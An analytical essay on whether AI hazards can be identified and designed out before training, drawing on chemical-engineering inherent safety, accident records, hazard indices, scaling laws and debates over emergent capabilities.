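# Whether AI Hazards Can Be Characterized Early Enough to Be Eliminated by Design

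## Why the design stage matters and what a designer must know

Inherent safety is the engineering principle that designers should remove or reduce a hazard through the basic choices that define a plant or product, so that its operators have less to control later. Chemical engineers named it in the late 1970s. The choices that most affect a hazard come at the start of a project, when designers know least about what they are building. Developers of large language models, the AI systems that write text and code by predicting what comes next, also make their most basic choices first, and they often find out what a model can do only after training it. How far inherent safety can apply to AI therefore depends on what developers can know about a model's hazards before training, and on which design choices that knowledge can support.

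### Avoiding a hazard and controlling one

Chemical engineers define a hazard as an inherent physical or chemical characteristic with the potential to harm people, the environment or property. AIChE (2012), an introduction to the subject from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, uses the example of chlorine, which is toxic to anyone who inhales it. A sound valve makes a leak less likely but doesn't make the chlorine less toxic. Only a change of material, quantity or operating conditions affects the hazard itself. In AI, a hazard is likewise a property of a model with the potential to cause harm, such as the ability to give working instructions for a nerve agent. That ability is a hazard regardless of how often anyone uses it.

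In 1977 Trevor Kletz, of the British chemical company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He asked whether plants needed to hold large quantities of flammable and toxic material, and whether they had to run at high temperatures and pressures. Murphy and Ackroyd's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, an article on the lessons of a 1974 explosion at a British chemical works, quotes him describing the approach as "the avoidance of hazards rather than their control by added-on protective equipment". Kletz did not want to ban plants with large inventories of these materials, and he conceded that alternatives would often be impossible. He asked only that designers make a low inventory one of their aims, instead of accepting whatever quantity the design called for, as they had in the past.

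An add-on safeguard leaves the hazard in place and is meant to keep it from causing harm. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, uses a lawn mower as an example. The fast, sharp blade is the hazard. The metal deck over the blade, the switch that disengages it when the user lets go of the handle, and the rule about steel-toed shoes are all add-on safeguards. A string trimmer eliminates that hazard because it cuts grass without the blade. A refusal filter on a language model is also an add-on safeguard, because it blocks requests for dangerous help but leaves the model able to give it.

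In 1984, methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant held 40 tonnes of this highly toxic intermediate, a substance made in one step of a process and used up in a later one. Edwards (2004) argues in *Are We Too Risk-Averse for Inherent Safety?* that the plant should not have stored any of it. The same raw materials, reacted in a different order, give the same final product without producing methyl isocyanate, so a plant built that way would have had none to release, whatever else went wrong. Where no such route exists, a designer can still reduce the quantity of the intermediate. Hendershot describes a European company that replaced its store of many tons of phosgene, another toxic intermediate, with a continuous unit that starts up when the next process needs phosgene and feeds it straight in.

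A design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. In the 1930s, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replaced toxic refrigerants such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide. They removed the dangers engineers had in mind, but their environmental damage came to light much later. Sometimes the hazardous property is also the useful one. AIChE gives the example of gasoline, which a refinery engineer can store in smaller amounts but cannot make nonflammable, because customers need it to burn. Some abilities of AI models look similar. A model that can find software flaws in order to repair them can also find them for someone who wants to break in.

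### Freedom to change and knowledge of the hazard

Early in a project, a process engineer knows the raw materials, products and by-products, the capacity, the main equipment, and a rough range of temperatures and pressures, according to *Inherent safety in process plant design* (Heikkilä, 1999). The industry's most widely used method for finding hazards is the hazard and operability study (Hazop), in which engineers go through detailed piping drawings vessel by vessel and pipe by pipe, asking what would happen with more flow, less flow, no flow or reverse flow. Those drawings do not exist early on, so a full Hazop comes too late for major changes. Switching to a different chemical route costs little at the preliminary stage, because nobody has built or ordered anything, but each later engineering or financial decision rules out some alternatives. Heikkilä's remedy was a safety index that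 needs only the early facts.

Part of the ignorance comes from how companies budget. Edwards observes that they do most of their safety work after a project has proved technically and economically feasible, and have few people to spare for it before then. He quotes a letter from Stanley Grossel, a process designer with half a century in the industry. Developers had often given Grossel a process and told him to design a plant for it. When he told his managers that the process was hazardous and ought to change, they answered that too much time and money had already gone into it, and that he should add whatever safety equipment it needed.

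Experience helps where a new design resembles an old one. Main (2002), in *Design Reviews*, recommends checklists from earlier designs for repetitive work, but warns that they may not apply to a wholly new design. Suppose designers replace a steel bracket with a lighter one that has plastic parts. The checklist for the steel version is unlikely to include creep, the slow deformation of a material under load, so it may give reviewers false confidence.

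Late changes can still be worth making. Santo, Rose and colleagues (2023) stress that engineers can apply inherently safer design throughout a plant's life, and operators of a running plant can always look for ways to store less hazardous material. By then, though, it is usually too late to change the chemistry.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the timing problem in general terms in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still control it but does not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his statement that once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". His subject was wider than plant design, and the late obstacles he describes include the companies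 and customers that by then depend on the technology, as well as the physical structures already built.

To keep control possible, Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct. He called the cost of remedying a wrong decision its "control cost". Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure all raise this cost, and his examples included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. The largest AI training runs share most of those features. Genus and Stirling also draw from his work the more hopeful point that knowledge about similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes, even before anyone has experience operating the technology.

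In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson disputes the first half of the dilemma. He argues that a new technology need not cause harm in a new way. A novel engine still burns fuel, so chemists can work out what its exhaust will do. Parson says most of the big successes in managing environmental, health and safety risks over some forty years involved familiar ways of causing harm, while the slow and bitter cases involved new ones. CFCs had been in use for decades when researchers discovered in the 1970s that chlorine from them destroys ozone in the stratosphere. Parson expects a newly identified mechanism of harm to be a better predictor of trouble than a new technology.

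This reply is serious but less reassuring than it first seems. Even the successes often came late. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone started to clean them up, and Parson grants that this sequence is tolerable only if the environment can recover from the delay. He also counts nuclear power as a success, which he credits to redundant layers of equipment, procedure and training in a small number of competently run facilities. Those are largely add-on safeguards, and they worked despite weak early knowledge. He places AI among the weakly defined technologies, whose many possible uses make them harder to understand and control. The reply does still suggest a better question for developers. Every model is new, so it is more useful to ask whether a particular dangerous ability would come from something they already understand.

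### How developers make a language model

A model's design stage is the period before its main training run, when the developer chooses the data, architecture, objective and scale.

Data selection starts with text from web pages, books, scientific papers and collections of computer code. The developer removes duplicates and junk and decides how much of each kind to keep. Leaving out a category of documents at this point takes only a filter and some computing time. Removing its influence after training is harder because the model doesn't store each document separately. What it learned is spread across its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers have methods for suppressing a piece of learned knowledge, but to get a model that was never trained on certain documents, they have to train one without them.

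A model's architecture is the arrangement of computations that use its parameters, including the number and width of its layers and how it relates one passage of text to another. The developer also chooses the scale, which is the number of parameters and the amount of text and computation. Developers first test these choices on small models, much as chemists run bench tests before building a pilot plant. Parameters trained for one architecture seldom work in another, so changing the architecture after training usually means starting again.

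Pretraining, the first and usually the largest phase of training, produces the base model and can run for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. This objective does not specify any ability in chemistry, programming or persuasion. The model learns such abilities to the extent that they help it predict text, so developers can specify the objective exactly and still not know what abilities will result. Developers save copies of the parameters during training and can return to an earlier one, but they cannot recover the money spent on computation.

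Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and can add to its abilities. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the parameters to favour those that scored well. A developer who dislikes the result can return to the base model and repeat post-training without repeating pretraining, though this is sometimes expensive.

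Engineers build a scaffold around the finished model, which is software that gives it tools, memory or a working procedure. They can rewrite the scaffold without changing the model's parameters, so mistakes in it are easy to undo. A better scaffold can also make the same model more capable, and a hazard that testers did not find in the bare model may appear at this stage.

How hard it is to reverse a deployment depends on who holds the model's weights. A company that runs the model on its own computers can add a filter or withdraw the model, though customers who have built products on it will object. A company that releases an open-weight model cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can retrain it and remove its add-on safeguards. Reversal therefore becomes much harder once pretraining ends and impossible once the weights are released. Much of the direct evidence about what a model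 can do arrives between those two points.

### Four questions about a hazard

To characterize a hazard, a developer has to answer four questions:

1. Does the hazard exist?
2. What produces it?
3. At what scale does it appear?
4. Does a given design change remove it?

A designer can know that a hazard is present without knowing what causes it. Murphy and Ackroyd describe a case from the manufacture of acid chlorides, where chemists traditionally used dimethylformamide as a catalyst. A side reaction between dimethylformamide and the chlorinating agent produced a potent carcinogen. Someone who knew only that the carcinogen was present could have protected workers with gloves and ventilation. Because the chemists knew its source, they could replace dimethylformamide with triethylamine, and the carcinogen no longer formed.

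One clear demonstration is enough to establish that a model has a hazard, but a test that finds none is much less conclusive, because the testers may not have tried hard enough at elicitation. Elicitation means bringing out what a trained model can do through prompting, fine-tuning, tools or more computation per answer. An ability may come from a body of specialist documents, a component of the architecture, a phase of reinforcement learning, or general skill with no single source, and a developer can leave out only some of these.

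In a plant, scale is the amount of hazardous material. Hendershot regards home refrigerators that run on flammable isobutane as a good example of inherent safety because they need as little as 120 grams of it. A model's scale is measured in parameters, data and computation, and no data sheet gives a safe amount of these. The safe amount is hardest to determine when a capability is emergent, meaning that larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and nobody predicted it from the smaller ones. Tests on a released model provide design-stage knowledge about its successor, as long as the successor does not cross a threshold that the tests could not reveal.

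The last question calls for a comparison between two models that differ as little as possible apart from the design change. The hazard has to be absent from the changed model and stay absent when someone fine-tunes that model or gives it the missing information. The comparison should also cover other hazards, because a design change can introduce new ones. Hendershot notes, for example, that replacing a toxic, flammable solvent with carbon dioxide means the process needs high temperature and high pressure.

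### Three answers in outline

One answer to the timing problem is that some hazards have known ingredients, which developers can leave out now. If a model learns to help with a dangerous pathogen mainly from an identifiable body of specialist text, the developer can remove that text before pretraining without forecasting anything else about the model. This applies the principle in Kletz's lecture title to training data. It works only if the ingredients can be separated from what makes the model useful (the second question) and the model cannot work out the missing part from what remains (the fourth).

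Others hold that capabilities can be known only by testing a trained model. On this view, training data and objectives lead to abilities too indirectly for anyone to trace the process in advance, so a design-stage claim that a hazard will or will not exist is a guess. Most safety work would then come after pretraining, and would consist of eliciting the model's capabilities, adding safeguards, and being prepared to withhold a model that fails its tests.

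A third position is that developers should limit general capability because nobody can forecast specific hazards. A developer might build a smaller model, train it with less computation, confine it to a narrow range of tasks, or omit components such as long-term memory. The nearest parallel is Kletz's low inventory, since a plant that holds less of everything has less to release, even if its designers have overlooked a danger. However, limiting capability reduces useful abilities along with dangerous ones. The developer also still needs a rough answer to the third question, which here means estimating a level of capability below which the serious hazards do not appear.

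## Chemical accident records: what was known when designs were fixed

Designers can eliminate a hazard by leaving out its ingredients only if someone has identified those ingredients in time. The record of whether this happens is short for AI but long for chemistry, because investigators can usually work out which reaction caused an explosion and then check whether anyone had described it before.

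### The reactive incidents of 1980 to 2001

In April 1998 a runaway reaction, one that produces heat faster than the equipment can remove it, caused an explosion at a dye plant in Paterson, New Jersey, and injured nine workers. People who followed the investigation asked for a wider inquiry into such accidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate, responded with *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002).

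The board's staff searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical literature and news reports. They counted incidents in which an uncontrolled reaction suddenly raised temperature, pressure or gas output and caused injury or death, significant property damage, contamination, or an order to evacuate or shelter. They left out transport, laboratories, mining, explosives manufacture and ordinary combustion. They found 167 incidents from January 1980 to June 2001, and 48 of them killed a total of 108 people.

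Publicly available literature documents the hazard in over 90 percent of the incidents. Over half involved chemicals not covered by the federal process safety rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). OSHA's rule listed 137 chemicals, of which only 38 were considered highly reactive. OSHA chose those 38 using ratings that the National Fire Protection Association devised for emergency crews. The ratings measure how unstable a substance is on its own and do not cover its reactions with other substances, except water. EPA chose its chemicals for toxicity and flammability and did not consider reactivity.

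Both lists therefore missed a large part of the problem. Contact between incompatible chemicals accounted for 36 percent of the incidents, and about 60 percent involved chemicals that the fire association had either not rated or rated zero. The board concluded that regulators could not cover reactive hazards with lists of single chemicals, because the danger depends on combinations, temperatures, quantities and impurities.

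The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Incident Data* (2003), which released the raw records, describes the count of 167 incidents as almost certainly an underestimate, since less severe accidents and near misses seldom reach a database. The board declined to infer accident rates or trends from the sample. Sources gave causes for only about 20 percent of the incidents, or roughly 33. Poor hazard identification or evaluation played a part in more than 60 percent of those, or about 20. The evidence that the hazards were on record is therefore much better than the evidence about why companies missed them.

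### A hazard nobody knew and a hazard nobody looked up

For each incident, the board's staff recorded whether the open literature described the reaction. If it did not, the designer could have learned of the hazard only through new research or a test. Before the 1970s, for example, a refrigerator designer could not have learned from any handbook that CFCs damage the ozone layer. When the literature did describe the reaction, the designer could have changed the process, but the knowledge was either not found or not acted on.

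The hazard that caused the explosion at Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, was already known. In April 1995 the company was blending aluminium powder with sodium hydrosulfite, both of which react with water, to make a product for precipitating gold. Water got into the blender, and the explosion and fire killed five employees. The Chemical Engineer (2024), a British trade magazine, reported that the blender used water for cooling and on its mechanical seal. Work continued even after operators had found water inside it on several occasions. The National Fire Protection Association rated the two ingredients 1 and 2 for reactivity on its scale of 0 to 4, too low for OSHA's list of highly hazardous chemicals, but the customer's safety data sheet rated the mixture 3. A different coolant and a dry seal would have removed the obvious ways for water to get in.

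Companies that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board surveyed shared general data sheets but did not usually share detailed test results, such as the temperature at which a mixture starts to decompose. One company could therefore have measured a hazard that a competitor could not look up. The same companies generally did not use the databases and software for spotting reactive hazards, although in some cases these tools would have identified a danger without any laboratory work.

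The search was also harder than the 90 percent figure suggests, because a designer has to think of the right combination before looking up its published reactions. A site with 20 substances has 190 possible pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), before counting impurities or unusual temperatures. Even so, the finding shows that most of these accidents could have been anticipated without new chemical knowledge.

### Which design phase the errors came from

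Kidam and Hurme (2012), in *Design as a contributor to chemical process accidents*, asked when designers had made the decisions that later failed. They studied 284 accidents involving major equipment, such as reactors, pipes and storage tanks. The cases came from the Failure Knowledge Database, an international collection whose reports often include flow diagrams and plant layouts. They counted a design error wherever the accident report recommended a change to the process or to its designed operating procedures. They found 526 errors, with at least one in 224 of the accidents (79 percent).

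They then assigned each error to the phase in which designers normally make the final decision of that type.

| Phase | What designers settle | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Reaction chemistry, data for scale-up | 26 | 5% |
| Preliminary engineering | Process concept, main units, operating conditions | 116 | 22% |
| Basic engineering | Piping and instrument diagrams, materials, preliminary layout | 170 | 32% |
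| Detailed engineering | Detailed piping and layout, mechanical and electrical design | 166 | 32% |
| Construction and start-up | Installation, changes on site | 26 | 5% |
| Operation | Later modifications | 22 | 4% |

The early phases together accounted for only 27 percent of the errors. In nearly all of these, designers had either misjudged how the chemicals would react or chosen the wrong process conditions. Kidam and Hurme regard such mistakes as more severe than later ones because they lead to further errors. If the reaction data are wrong, engineers will go on to choose the wrong materials, cooling and relief valves.

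The share of errors assigned to each design phase depends heavily on the classification. Kidam and Hurme compare their figures with those of a 1984 study by Haastrup, who assigned no errors to research and development and many more than they did to detailed design. They suggest that Haastrup may have classed a runaway reaction as a badly specified reactor, where they classed it as a failure to analyse the reaction. Both descriptions can be true of the same accident. The definition of an error also relies on hindsight, since it is based on what investigators wanted to change afterwards, which is little evidence of what the designer had reason to suspect.

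In *Inherently safer design review and their timing during chemical process development*, Kidam, Sahak and colleagues (2016) used accident cases from the same database and from Chemical Safety Board investigations to schedule inherently safer design reviews. They thought existing guidelines for these reviews were too general and did not specify what to check or when. Their guidelines give detailed criteria for each phase and schedule each review alongside the decision it is meant to inform. The earlier error counts suggest that such a review should start with reactivity and operating conditions, while the company is still choosing its process.

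In *Safer Design*, Dalzell and Willing, who worked for BP Amoco, write that oil companies' first formal safety assessments came once most of the design was fixed. They also had doubts about engineering codes. A code records past mistakes, but many codes list requirements without the reasons for them, so designers can comply without thinking about the hazard behind a requirement.

A more basic limitation of accident samples is that they leave out the hazards that designers successfully removed. If a chemist changes the route and a toxic intermediate never forms, no database gains an entry. The 79 percent figure therefore does not measure how often a design error leads to an accident, and the 90 percent figure is not the share of all chemical hazards that the literature describes. Partial successes do sometimes appear, but as accidents. Murphy and Ackroyd describe one such case, a 2008 runaway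 at a West Virginia insecticide plant that would have been far worse without inherent safety measures taken during design. These samples are good evidence that companies overlook known hazards, but we can learn little from them about how well early design work performs overall.

### Scoring a process with little data

An engineer comparing two chemical routes on paper must judge their hazards without waiting for an accident, knowing little more than the chemicals involved and the rough conditions. The established Dow and Mond indices, which rate fire and explosion hazards, need details of equipment and plant layout that do not yet exist. In 1993 Edwards and Lawrence published a simpler index for choosing a route, based on inventory, flammability, explosiveness, toxicity, temperature, pressure and yield. Heikkilä extended this approach in 1999, adding factors such as the heat of side reactions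 and the type of equipment.

Her index is the sum of a chemical part and a process part, and a lower total means an inherently safer process. She assumes the worst case throughout. The reaction score comes from the heat released per gram of the whole reaction mixture. The designer can calculate that heat from published enthalpies of formation, which give the energy change when a compound forms from its elements:

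ΔH(reaction) = Σ H(products) − Σ H(reactants)

Heikkilä assesses interactions between chemicals on the site using a published matrix of what happens when different classes of substance meet. For each substance, the designer adds up scores for flammability, explosiveness and toxicity, and keeps only the highest sum. Since nobody has sized the vessels yet, the designer estimates the inventory by assuming each vessel holds an hour's flow. The last item, process structure, scores the arrangement of the plant against a database of recommended designs and past accidents.

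The table applies the index to two hypothetical routes to the same product. Route A passes through a very toxic intermediate under mild conditions. Route B avoids the intermediate but needs more heat and pressure.

| Item and possible score | What the designer must know | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reaction heat (0–4) | Enthalpies of formation | 700 J/g: 2 | 400 J/g: 1 |
| Worst side reaction heat (0–4) | Side reactions and their enthalpies | 900 J/g: 2 | 500 J/g: 1 |
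| Chemical interaction (0–4) | Which substances on site react together | Fire: 4 | Heat: 2 |
| Worst substance (0–14) | Flash point, boiling point, explosion limits, exposure limit | 3 + 1 + 6 = 10 | 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 |
| Corrosiveness (0–2) | Construction material | Stainless steel: 1 | Stainless steel: 1 |
| **Chemical part (0–28)** | | **19** | **12** |
| Inventory (0–5) | Mass flows | 60 t: 3 | 60 t: 3 |
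| Temperature (0–4) | Highest temperature | 80 °C: 1 | 220 °C: 2 |
| Pressure (0–4) | Highest pressure | 3 bar: 0 | 60 bar: 3 |
| Equipment (0–4) | Most hazardous equipment type | Ordinary reactor: 2 | Gas compressor: 3 |
| Process structure (0–5) | Experience with similar plants | Sound practice: 1 | No data: 2 |
| **Process part (0–22)** | | **7** | **13** |
| **Total (0–50)** | | **26** | **25** |

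Toxicity accounts for three of the seven points in the chemical difference, more than any other item. Route A's intermediate has a workplace exposure limit of 0.02 parts per million and scores the maximum of 6, while the worst substance in Route B has a limit of 20 parts per million and scores 3. Route B scores six points higher than Route A on the remaining items, mainly because of its pressure, temperature and compressor, so the totals differ by one point. That is too little to decide between the routes, but the separate scores show the designer what the choice involves. Heikkilä also advises looking at every subindex before deciding. In her test, she scored two sections of an acetic acid plant, leaving out process structure. The reaction section scored 29 and the distillation section 19, so the reaction section was the place to look for improvements.

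The weights are partly a matter of opinion. Heikkilä based them on a survey of eight safety experts and her own judgement, and critics of such indices object that the user inherits the developer's view of which hazards matter most. She replies that any single total needs weights of some kind. The inventory scale is a harder problem because up to one tonne inside the process area scores zero, yet Dalzell and Willing warn that less than 500 kilograms of hydrocarbons can cause a major explosion. They would prefer a plant that holds more material but seldom leaks to a smaller one with more places to leak from.

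The index also can't score a reaction the designer doesn't know about, so an unknown reaction adds nothing to the total, just as an impossible one would. Suppose a laboratory later finds that Route B has a side reaction releasing 1,500 joules per gram. Route B's score for that item rises from 1 to 3, its total becomes 27, and Route A is now the better choice.

### A reaction missed in scale-up

T2 Laboratories, a small company in Florida, made a gasoline additive by reacting sodium metal with an organic compound in a solvent. Its chemists had worked out the recipe in small laboratory batches before the company moved to a large reactor. In December 2007 the reactor's cooling system failed, and the batch grew hot enough for the sodium to react with the solvent. This second reaction released much more heat than the intended one. The reactor exploded, killing four people.

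Reactions are harder to cool in larger vessels. The heat a reaction produces grows with the volume of the mixture, while the heat that escapes through the vessel wall grows with the wall's area. An 8,000-litre vessel is 20 times as wide as a one-litre flask of the same shape, so it has one-twentieth of the wall area for each litre of contents. A reaction that would destroy a full-size reactor can therefore go unnoticed in a flask, because the flask loses enough heat to the room.

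Murphy and Ackroyd write that an incident was almost inevitable because the company did not understand the thermal hazards. By the time the pressure was high enough to open the relief system, nobody could have stopped the reaction. The vessel, rated to 600 pounds per square inch, burst with the energy of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. They point out that a vessel that vented, or even failed, at a much lower pressure would have released far less energy. That change would have limited the damage, but removing the second reaction required a different solvent or a different route.

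An accelerating rate calorimeter would have shown T2's chemists the danger. This instrument warms a few grams of the mixture stepwise in a sealed container. When the sample begins to heat itself, the surrounding oven matches its temperature so that almost no heat escapes, and the instrument records how fast temperature and pressure rise. Testing the full mixture past the normal operating temperature would have revealed a second, steeper rise. A cheaper first screen is differential scanning calorimetry, which heats a few milligrams and measures the heat they give off. Both tests were standard, and five years earlier the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had listed them among the sources of reactivity data it wanted OSHA to require companies to consult.

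### What a model designer has instead

The plainest difference between the two fields is that chemists have property tables. They measure a flash point once, and the number holds in every plant that uses the substance. Nobody has a table that gives the contribution of a document, or of ten thousand documents, to a model's ability to design a pathogen. A developer can identify possible sources of that ability by asking biologists which texts describe dangerous methods, much as chemists treat certain molecular groups, such as peroxides, as a warning sign. Heikkilä notes that such a group does not prove a substance hazardous, and that its absence does not guarantee stability. A list of dangerous texts has the same two weaknesses. It may also miss abilities that a model develops from harmless texts, much as the federal lists missed reactions between chemicals that looked safe separately.

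A chemist who knows the reactants and products can use the enthalpy equation to calculate the heat of a reaction that nobody has yet run, and conservation of energy limits how much energy the mixture can release. A model designer has no comparable equation for predicting a model's abilities, or an upper limit on them, from its training set and architecture. But the chemist's calculation covers only the reactions someone thought to include. In that respect, T2's designers were no better off than an AI developer who has not imagined a particular misuse.

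Standard tests come closest to having a counterpart in AI, because developers can train small models before a large one. Chemists know what changes when a vessel gets bigger, mainly that heat escapes less easily, so they can use a calorimeter to test a few grams of material under the thermal conditions of several tonnes. Nobody knows what conditions would make a small language model show everything a large one will be able to do. Finding no hazard in a small model is therefore weaker evidence of safety than finding none in a calorimeter test.

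The habit of checking existing records transfers to AI better than any of the tools. A developer whose planned model closely resembles an existing one should already know about the hazards testers have reported. The review schedule also transfers, because a question about training data is most useful while developers are choosing the data. But the 90 percent figure comes from an industry with a vast published literature on how substances react, and nobody should expect a similar share of AI hazards to be on record already. A developer could already draw up an index like Heikkilä's for models, but many of its entries would be guesses, and any ability nobody had thought to test for would score zero.

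## Forecasting studies: what can be predicted before a large training run

AI developers have one formula that uses results from small training runs to forecast how well a large model will predict text. The forecasts are often very accurate, and developers use them to plan their most expensive training runs. But a hazard is something a model can do, and developers can forecast text prediction accurately and still have little idea what the finished model will be able to do.

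### How a scaling law works

Developers judge a model's predictions by its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. Training lowers this loss, and developers measure it on text held out of the training data. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity equals the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as unsure of the next token as someone guessing a coin toss.

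A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to a model's size, data or training computation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, describes the finding behind these formulas. When researchers increased the number of parameters, the amount of text and the amount of computation in the right proportions, the loss fell smoothly along a power law. The simplest version uses computation alone:

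loss = E + A·C^(−α)

Here *C* is the computation used in training, usually counted in arithmetic operations. *E* is the irreducible loss, the level a model would approach with unlimited computation, and it is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. *A* is the gap between the loss and *E* when *C* equals one unit, and α determines how fast the gap shrinks. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the gap by 10^(−α).

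To fit the law, a developer trains a series of small models with the same general architecture on the same mix of data. At each level of computation, the developer tries several model sizes and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The developer then uses a standard fitting program to find the values of *E*, *A* and α that best fit these losses.

Suppose three test runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of computation and reach losses of 3.00, 2.75 and 2.55. The loss fell by 0.25 and then by 0.20, so each tenfold increase in computation leaves 0.8 of the gap between the loss and *E*. This gives an α of about 0.097, an *A* of 1.25 and an *E* of 1.75. A run with 1,000 times the computation of the largest test should then reach a loss of 1.75 + 1.25 × 0.8⁵, or about 2.16. If the third loss had been 2.54, the forecast would have been 2.09. Small errors grow over a long extrapolation, so developers fit the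 curve to many more than three runs.

Predicting a large model's loss by extrapolating from smaller training runs works well when done carefully. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used no more than one ten-thousandth of its computation. But the fitted curve applies only to one combination of architecture, data and training method, so developers need to fit a new curve if they change any of these.

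### From loss to ability

Loss is an average over many tokens, most of them unrelated to any hazard. A drop of 0.01 could come from a model getting better at predicting spelling, legal boilerplate or organic chemistry. Kearns points out that the original scaling laws covered only the prediction of text from the same source as the training data. Researchers had to find out separately that better prediction also improves summaries, translations and answers.

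Success at a whole task can rise abruptly even if a lower loss makes every step more reliable. If a task has *n* steps that must all go right, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | almost 0 |
| 0.97 | 74% | 22% | 0.2% |
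| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

When the success rate per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the model goes from almost always failing the 50-step task to completing it more often than not. Testers who gave the weakest of these models 100 attempts at that task would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no successes. They might reasonably report that the model lacked the ability, even though a modest improvement would produce it.

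In real tasks, some steps are harder than others, and a model can sometimes notice and fix its own mistakes. Still, a developer who knows the steps and can score each one separately could predict the rise. For a dangerous task, the developer would need experts to divide it into steps, and would then have to write a safe test for each step and correctly identify the hardest.

Some researchers forecast from benchmark scores instead of loss. Kearns describes the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues (2024), which condense the scores of many existing models into a few capability numbers and use those to predict performance on a new task. This avoids training a series of small models. But when Kearns fitted the method to results from a public leaderboard, the main capability number was largely a proxy for model size, and the fit reflected the peculiarities of the benchmarks used. His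 own version, which accounts for measurement error, predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately. Both methods require a benchmark for the ability being forecast, so forecasters must already know that the ability is worth measuring.

### The dispute over emergent capabilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected examples of abrupt rises in model performance. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near zero or chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climbed steeply.

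Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied the next year with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which attributed the apparent jumps in ability to the choice of metric. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a sum with four of its five digits right, so a model can improve for a long time before its score moves, as in the 50-step task. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of edits needed to correct each answer, the jump became a gradual improvement. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

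Their explanation covers many cases but probably not all of them. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) cites researchers who found that some sharp rises persist on continuous metrics. It also describes a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues of 34 transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The models' in-context learning, meaning their use of earlier text to improve later predictions, rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. The loss itself is measured in nats, so pass-or-fail scoring can't explain that jump.

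Later work also improved the choice of predictor. According to Kendiukhov, a model's pretraining loss predicts its abilities better than its number of parameters does, and performance on a hard task may stay at chance until the loss falls below some threshold. This helps forecast an ability whose threshold researchers have already located. But they need models on both sides of the threshold to locate it, so somebody must already have trained a model with the ability.

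OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes how the company successfully predicted the model's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Extrapolation would have failed on another task in the report, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models did worse on this task as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

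All-or-nothing scoring can make an ability seem to appear suddenly, but it is often the right measure for hazards. A synthesis with one wrong step may yield nothing dangerous, and a partly correct attempt to break into a computer usually fails. Partial-credit scoring therefore doesn't make a working capability arrive any less abruptly, but it can give warning by detecting progress in small models that would all score zero on the complete task.

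### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published a post in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave log-perplexity figures for the company's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on held-out code from its own codebase. Pachocki matched several levels of log-perplexity to the abilities OpenAI had seen at those levels. The middle column below converts each figure into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, making the usual assumption that the logarithms are natural.

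| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Not yet known |

Small differences in this number corresponded to large differences in ability. OpenAI had been testing its models on unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results started once it upgraded to the model at about 0.76. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that such abilities would appear at these levels. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

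OpenAI had better information than any outside forecaster, including its own small runs and years of internal measurements, but it still could not say which abilities a given loss would bring. Pachocki was also arguing for perplexity as a shared measure of progress, so he had some reason to play down this weakness. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted where capabilities would fall on the scale.

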